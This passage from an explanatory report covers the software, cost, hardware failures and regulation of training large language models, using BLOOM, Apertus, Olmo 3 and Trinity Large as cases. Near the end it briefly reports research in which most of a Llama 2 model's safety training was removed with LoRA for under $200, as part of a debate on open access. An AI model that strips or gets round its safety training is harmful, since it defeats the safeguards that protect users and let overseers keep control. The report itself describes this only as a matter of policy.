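- A GH200 lets its CPU and GPU share memory, and Linux sometimes left copies of recently read files in the GPU's part. A bug stopped them from moving out, so training ran out of memory on unpredictable servers. The engineers cleared these copies before each job and rejected any server that could not offer at least 90% of its GPU memory.
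- A bug in the core of Linux crashed servers during long jobs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had validated for Alps lacked the fix. The engineers built a workaround into NVIDIA's driver.
- Other users of the shared disks slowed the run, until the team moved its 63 terabytes of training data to solid-state storage.
- An NVIDIA compiler library occasionally crashed when a job started. The team could not easily reproduce this in tests, but at full scale it stopped almost every job.

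The last problem is that when a run uses thousands of GPUs, at least one is likely to fail at the start. If each of 4,096 GPUs has a 0.1% chance of failing, all of them start successfully less than 2% of the time.

Megatron-LM needed fewer changes to run on 4,096 GPUs. The team combined many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones and interleaved the pipeline more. It also switched off a feature that delayed some gradients, because the delay had made training less stable. Each GPU then processed 723 tokens per second, an MFU of about 33%. This was 80% of the speed per GPU on 32 GPUs.

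At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic, so about a third of the time would go to failures, restarts and other overhead. They estimate that the main run used 6 million GPU-hours, not counting downtime and the slow early period.

The team reused this work for its next model. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used the same fork to continue training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, including image and audio data. They converted the images and audio into tokens beforehand, so the training code could handle them almost like text.

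### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, maintains its own training library, OLMo-core, which runs on PyTorch. According to *OLMo* (2024), the institute based its first model's code on code from MosaicML, now part of Databricks, and MosaicML also shared its experience with FSDP.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for training a model with 32 billion parameters. The main phase, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took 9.5 days on 512 H100 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. Two shorter phases, one on selected data and one on long documents, brought pretraining to about 47 days. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took nine more days.

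At $2 per GPU-hour, 56 days on the full cluster would cost $2.75 million. That covers only the training run, not salaries or the experiments used to develop the training recipe.

### Arcee's Trinity Large

Arcee AI, a US start-up, used to adapt other companies' open models for business customers, but in July 2025 it decided to train a large model of its own. Its *The Trinity Manifesto* explains that further fine-tuning had brought diminishing returns on some tasks and that customers increasingly asked where a model's data came from. In the Interconnects interview *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, chief executive Mark McQuade added that many US companies did not want to use Chinese models, while Meta had largely stopped providing an alternative.

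Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of which it uses for each token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300 GPUs and a modified version of TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training library (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). They first practised on two smaller models, Nano (6 billion parameters) and Mini (26 billion).

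Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the models every day, and two other companies did much of the remaining work. Prime Intellect managed the GPU clusters and helped adapt the training software to them. Matej Sirovatka, the report's first author, works there. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data and generated over 8 trillion tokens of it with language models, mostly by rewriting good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. Generating those tokens took clusters of up to 2,048 H100s, which Prime Intellect supplied.

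The team used FSDP with hybrid sharding, so each of 16 groups of 128 GPUs held one complete copy of the model. It trained most of the model with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two. At about 12 bytes per parameter, the model states take up 4.8 terabytes, or 37.5 gigabytes per GPU. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the team didn't need tensor or pipeline parallelism.

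The team kept expert parallelism within each server of eight GPUs. Each GPU ran 32 of the 256 experts in every expert layer, and tokens reached their experts over NVLink rather than the slower network between servers. To suit the hardware, the team designed Trinity Large to send each token to four experts instead of the eight smaller ones used in Nano and Mini, which means fewer copies to send and larger matrices to multiply. After 4.9 trillion tokens, the team raised the batch from six sequences per GPU to eight, which made training faster.

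**Changes to TorchTitan.** Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, called TorchTitan "an excellent base" but said it needed many modifications. The team adapted a version of the Muon optimizer from a Microsoft project to work across GPUs and later added fine-tuning. It also replaced TorchTitan's data loader, which cuts a long document into consecutive sequences, so a few long documents can dominate a batch. The new code keeps thousands of documents open and takes the next piece from a random one. When the team switched to it late in the run, the step-to-step variation in the model's error fell by a factor of 2.4, although the mix of data changed at the same time.

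**Finding a usable PyTorch.** B300s were so new that the team had to use nightly builds, the unfinished versions of PyTorch published every day. Early builds of version 2.10 did not fully support the chip, and later ones ran more slowly on it. The team found a good build by binary search, which means testing a build in the middle of the range, checking whether the slowdown has already appeared, and repeating with the earlier or later half. With 64 builds, for example, six tests are enough to find where the slowdown began.

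In the slides for his talk *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, Sirovatka mentioned an upgrade that reduced training speed by 10%, which would add almost four days to a 33-day run. A nightly build of version 2.11 later made training about 5% faster.

GPUs failed intermittently, often with the same error codes, until firmware updates made the failures less frequent. Atkins recalled that the data centre also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. The team kept spare servers, made restarts faster, and set up an alert for when three minutes passed without a completed training step.

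**Collapsing experts.** The first ten days went badly for another reason. Training looked normal at first, but after about a trillion tokens the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts, and the model stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and other single changes helped only for a while. Short of time, the team made six changes at once:

1. It introduced a new way of balancing the experts.
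2. It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.
3. It added a small penalty for very large output scores. A bug set this penalty to zero, so it took effect only later in the run.
4. It added another penalty for uneven use of experts within a sequence.
5. It doubled the number of ordinary layers at the start of the model from three to six.
6. It stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents in the same sequence.

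The usual balancing method adds a number to each expert's score, raising it by a fixed amount when the expert has too few tokens and lowering it by the same amount when it has too many. Because the amount never shrinks, the numbers keep jumping around the right value. Arcee's version makes larger adjustments for larger imbalances, so an expert with half the average load gets 76% of the maximum adjustment, and one that is 5% below average gets 10%. Training then remained stable to the end, but nobody knows which of the six changes were necessary.

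### What the $20 million covers

Arcee's launch post for Trinity Large, which Interconnects quotes, put the cost of the whole effort at $20 million, covering computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. Training the base model of Trinity Large took 33 days, according to The Decoder, which attributes the figure to the company. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* combined the two figures, although they measure different things, and described the model as "trained for approximately $20 million over just 33 days".

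The 33 days on 2,048 GPUs amount to 1.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $8 million at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, well under half of the total. Nano and Mini took another 0.9 million GPU-hours on older chips.

Even so, it was a large bet for a start-up. The Decoder put the sum at about half the venture capital Arcee had raised, while McQuade said it was 65% to 70% of the company's capital. Arcee also gave up most of its paid customer work during those months because the same people had to train the models.

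Arcee may not stay with TorchTitan. NVIDIA reports in a customer story, which is also advertising, that Arcee plans to use Megatron for future large-scale pretraining.

### Comparing the runs

The figures in the last row assume six FLOPs per active parameter per token, a rule Ai2 also used to compare models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The Apertus figure is instead the team's own estimate, which is slightly higher than the rule would give.

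| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3 32B | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Library | Megatron-DeepSpeed | Fork of Megatron-LM | OLMo-core | Modified TorchTitan |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion (13 billion per token) |
| Tokens | 350 billion | 15 trillion | 5.5 trillion in the main phase | 17 trillion |
| GPUs | 384 A100s | 2,048–4,096 GH200s | 512–1,024 H100s | 2,048 B300s |
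| Pretraining time | 3.5 months | About 3 months | 47 days | 33 days |
| GPU-hours | 1.1 million | 6 million | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Source of computing | French public supercomputer | Grant from CSCS | Ai2's dedicated cluster | Clusters managed by Prime Intellect |
| Training FLOPs | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Open-source libraries saved BigScience, the Swiss team and Arcee from having to invent a way to divide a model among GPUs. Sirovatka noted that the Trinity team had succeeded with "a codebase we didn't write". Ai2 saved less work because it wrote and maintains its own library, though that library is built on PyTorch. The Swiss and Arcee teams spent much of their effort on new model components, storage, drivers and recovery from failures. They also had expert help that does not come with a free library. Engineers from NVIDIA and from HPE, which built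 Alps, co-wrote Coles and colleagues' paper, and Prime Intellect helped Arcee.

Dividing the computation by the GPU-hours gives about 230 trillion FLOPs per second for each of Arcee's B300s, compared with 300 trillion for each of Ai2's much older H100s in the main phase. Including attention, which this estimate leaves out, would raise Arcee's figure somewhat. Arcee's model, Trinity Large, uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token, which probably explains most of the difference. Immature software and frequent faults on the new chips may have widened it.

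All four runs were small compared with the largest of their time. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about seven times as much computation as BLOOM. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used over five times as much as Apertus and about 33 times as much as Olmo 3, both from 2025. Trinity Large used about an eighth as much as Meituan's LongCat-2.0 from the same year. Trinity Large was also far below 10²⁵ FLOPs, the threshold in EU law that *EngGPT2* cites for reporting on systemic risk. The leading closed developers seldom publish such figures for their newest models, so the gap to the frontier in 2025 and 2026 was probably larger than these comparisons suggest.

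More computation did not always produce a better model. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus used about six times as much computation in pretraining as a later version of Olmo 3 trained for step-by-step reasoning, but in Ai2's tests Apertus scored 36% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the Olmo model scored 96%. Ai2 chose the tests, and the two teams had different aims. The Swiss team behind Apertus devoted about 40% of its pretraining data to languages other than English, and it did not use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until Apertus 1.5.

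## If the software is free, what still limits frontier-scale training?

Money is the largest obstacle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest training run of known size. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, almost 400 times as much computation as Arcee's Trinity Large. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million. It got the same result by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 and by adding the cost of electricity to the value the GPUs lost during the run. Both calculations rely on vague public statements by xAI.

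Other developers have probably trained larger models since without publishing the figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for the difference, because their performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is roughly 5. If Grok 4 was typical of its time, a frontier run one year later would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs and cost about $1.7 billion.

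The final run is also only a small part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

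The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough estimates, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

A newcomer can skip some of this exploration by reading what others have published or training on the output of their models. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

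Leading AI companies keep spending more on computing. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This pays for serving customers as well as for training. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the prospectus for the company's share offering, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The difference is probably due to two items that Forlini lists separately: $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion for leases on Anthropic's own data centres.

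### What a better library can save

Denain and Wu convert computation into money with this formula:

Cost = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOPs, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, on 20,000 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. Its engineers then find a way to raise MFU from 30% to 45%.

| | MFU of 30% | MFU of 45% |
|---|---|---|
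| Useful FLOPs per second per GPU | 297 trillion | 445 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 93.6 million | 62.4 million |
| Cost | $187 million | $125 million |
| Duration | 195 days | 130 days |

The company saves $62 million and more than two months. The money would pay 100 engineers $600,000 each, so a large developer can justify writing its own training software even when good free software is available. For a run the size of Olmo 3's, at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, the same improvement saves about $700,000, enough to pay one or two engineers.

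A better library gives a small team the same 1.5-fold gain, but the team needs a much larger gain. With $10 million, it can afford 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at an MFU of 30% and 8 × 10²⁴ at 45%, which is still less than a tenth of the run in the table. At the frontier, where computation grows fivefold a year, a factor of 1.5 equals about three months of growth. Even a perfect library, with an MFU of 100%, would be only slightly more than twice as fast as one at 45%.

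### What the leading laboratories keep private

Developers do not publish the training code for most notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 came without training code and only four had it under an open-source licence. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their largest models. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the hardware and the training method.

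A few facts about their software are public. Google's Gemini reports name JAX and Pathways, an internal system that coordinates chips across data centres. Anthropic's prospectus mentions a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to chips. According to Forlini, it covers Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and NVIDIA and AMD GPUs from several cloud providers, and the company says building it took years of significant investment. None of the open libraries in the earlier sections does this. How Anthropic divides a single model among chips remains unknown.

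ByteDance built the system described in *MegaScale* on top of Megatron-LM and raised the MFU by a factor of 1.34, to 55.2%, which would cut the time for a run of fixed size by a quarter. This is the best public measure of what private engineering can add to a free library, though it overstates the gain from software alone because ByteDance also changed the model's layers and the optimizer. Megatron has also improved since 2024. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) continues ByteDance's series and describes a production system for models that handle several kinds of data.

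DeepSeek published the code itself, in parts. DeepSeek (2025) announced that it would open one repository a day for five days from 24 February 2025. The main releases were:

| Release | Purpose |
|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Fast attention for DeepSeek's models |
| DeepEP | Communication between experts |
| DeepGEMM | 8-bit matrix multiplication |
| DualPipe | A pipeline schedule |
| EPLB | Spreading busy experts evenly over GPUs |
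| 3FS | A file system for training data and checkpoints |

DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. With eight stages on eight GPUs, the first GPU holds stages 1 and 8, the second holds 2 and 7, and so on. Each GPU usually has a forward pass from one direction and a backward pass from the other, so it can overlap the two, as in Megatron Core. The pipeline also spends less time filling and emptying, but the GPUs together have to store two copies of the parameters.

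DeepSeek has not released HAI-LLM, the training framework that connects these parts. It said it did not publish its inference engine because the code had diverged too far from an old fork of vLLM and depended on the company's own cluster tools, and because a small research team had no time to maintain a large open project. It wrote nothing about the training framework except that it relies on PyTorch. The same reasons may apply to HAI-LLM, but DeepSeek has not said so.

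Outsiders have managed without HAI-LLM. NVIDIA, for example, uses DeepEP to run DeepSeek-V3 in Megatron Core. When a company publishes its most difficult components, other maintainers can supply the rest within a year or so. They can't do this for components that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have never described.

### Failures in large runs

Training software also has to keep working when hardware fails, which gets harder with every added chip. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update firmware. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most often in the GPUs and their memory.

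The job stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, although each GPU caused a stop only once every six years on average. If GPUs failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, the job would stop every 30 minutes. If each stop took ten minutes of restarting and repeated work, the smaller cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one a third, with the same software and chips.

Developers therefore try to shorten each stop, for example by saving checkpoints more often and letting software find the faulty machine. Meta kept more than 90% of its training time productive and needed significant manual work only three times. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% productive time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

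For the Swiss team behind Apertus, the share was about 65%. The measures differ somewhat because the Swiss figure includes other overhead. But going from 65% to 97% would make a run about 1.5 times as fast, the same gain as raising the MFU from 30% to 45%. Much of an experienced company's advantage may come from knowledge of its own machines that no general library contains.

### Do coding agents replace the specialists?

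People with this experience are expensive. In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the frontier models it examined. If AI agents could do the work, small teams would benefit most, because they cannot hire a specialist for every layer of the system.

Agents now write a lot of code. According to PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026), the company merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In training software, DeepSpeed's maintainers write code with AI tools, and the Shenzhen engineers who trained DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips had an agent tune their slowest kernels. Success in these tasks is quick to test, since engineers can check whether a kernel gives the right numbers and runs faster.

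Diagnosing failures in a large run is harder to automate. The memory fault on Alps appeared on unpredictable servers, and Arcee's experts collapsed only after about a trillion tokens. An agent can read logs continuously and suggest causes, but testing a suggestion may take hours on thousands of GPUs, and the cluster's owner has to give the agent access. No team has yet published a frontier-scale run in which agents replaced experienced engineers. Agents probably already reduce the number of specialists a medium-sized run needs, though nobody has measured by how much.

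The agents also help the leaders, who can run more of them and test more of their ideas. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that works, expertise would become cheaper, and computing power would account for even more of the gap between large and small developers.

### Export controls and computation thresholds

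US export controls restrict access to advanced chips but generally not to open-source training software. Under the Export Administration Regulations, software that anyone can obtain without restriction counts as "published" and, apart from some encryption software, falls outside the rules. NVIDIA can therefore post Megatron Core on GitHub, where engineers in China can download it, but it needs a licence to send them its best GPUs.

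The chip rules date from October 2022. Since a revision a year later, they have rated a chip by its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The rules have loosened at times, as in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips up to about the level of the H200.

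DeepSeek used software to recover part of the performance that chip controls had taken away. NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, with the same peak speed as an H100 but slower links between chips. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote DeepEP and DualPipe largely to keep them busy despite the slower links. Software could not supply more chips, however, and the 2023 revision of the rules covered the H800 as well.

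Laws that regulate the models themselves also set thresholds based on training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and sets stricter duties for those with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

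Computation is a better basis for a regulatory threshold than software. It requires chips that few companies own and a regulator can count, and a developer can estimate the total computation from the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Software is harder to regulate because anyone can copy the code without leaving a trace, and the same library can train a small model on eight GPUs or a large one on eight thousand with a few changes in a settings file.

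Training compute is still an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. At $2 per GPU-hour and an MFU between 30% and 45%, reaching the European threshold costs $12 million to $19 million, and that cost falls as chips improve. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOPs and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. A rule meant for a few exceptional models will soon cover many ordinary ones unless lawmakers raise its threshold, as the AI Act allows the European Commission to do.

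Some capable models may also stay below the compute threshold, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers benefits from computation that isn't counted in its own total. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude.

### Should more people be able to train such models?

Supporters of wider access note that outsiders can check little today. Stanford HAI warns that without training code, independent researchers can't reproduce results or verify safety claims. In 2025, industry produced 87 notable models and academia produced one. More developers would also mean more competition.

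Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, share the aim but doubt that free software can achieve it. They argue that copying a program costs almost nothing, whereas a large model needs expensive computing to train and then more to run. Well-funded private companies trained all of the strongest and most-used open models. In May 2025, Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a comparable OLMo 2 model. These companies can stop releasing models or tighten their licences whenever they like.

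Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for computing, including for running models after training, and to place it under public control. They cite examples such as GPS and CERN, the European physics laboratory, to answer the objection that public projects are slow and easily captured by interest groups. BLOOM and Apertus fit the proposal, since both were trained on public supercomputers. But because Tan and colleagues focus on access, they do little to answer people who think some models should not be widely available at all.

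Some people worry that having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will build something dangerous or release it carelessly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that for some future models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits, partly because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Regulators would also have more companies to watch, and each company might feel pressure to test less to keep up with the others.

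Training a frontier model from scratch still takes hundreds of millions of dollars and a very large cluster, so free software enables few additional dangerous developers to do it. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that they could remove most of the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA, one GPU and less than $200. Free software makes this kind of misuse easier, and the cost of computing hardly limits it.

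Even so, restricting the libraries would be a poor remedy. The code has already been widely copied, LoRA takes little programming, and the largest developers have their own systems, so restrictions would mainly hurt universities and small companies. Whether to release a capable model's weights is a more important decision, because anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of the original training run.
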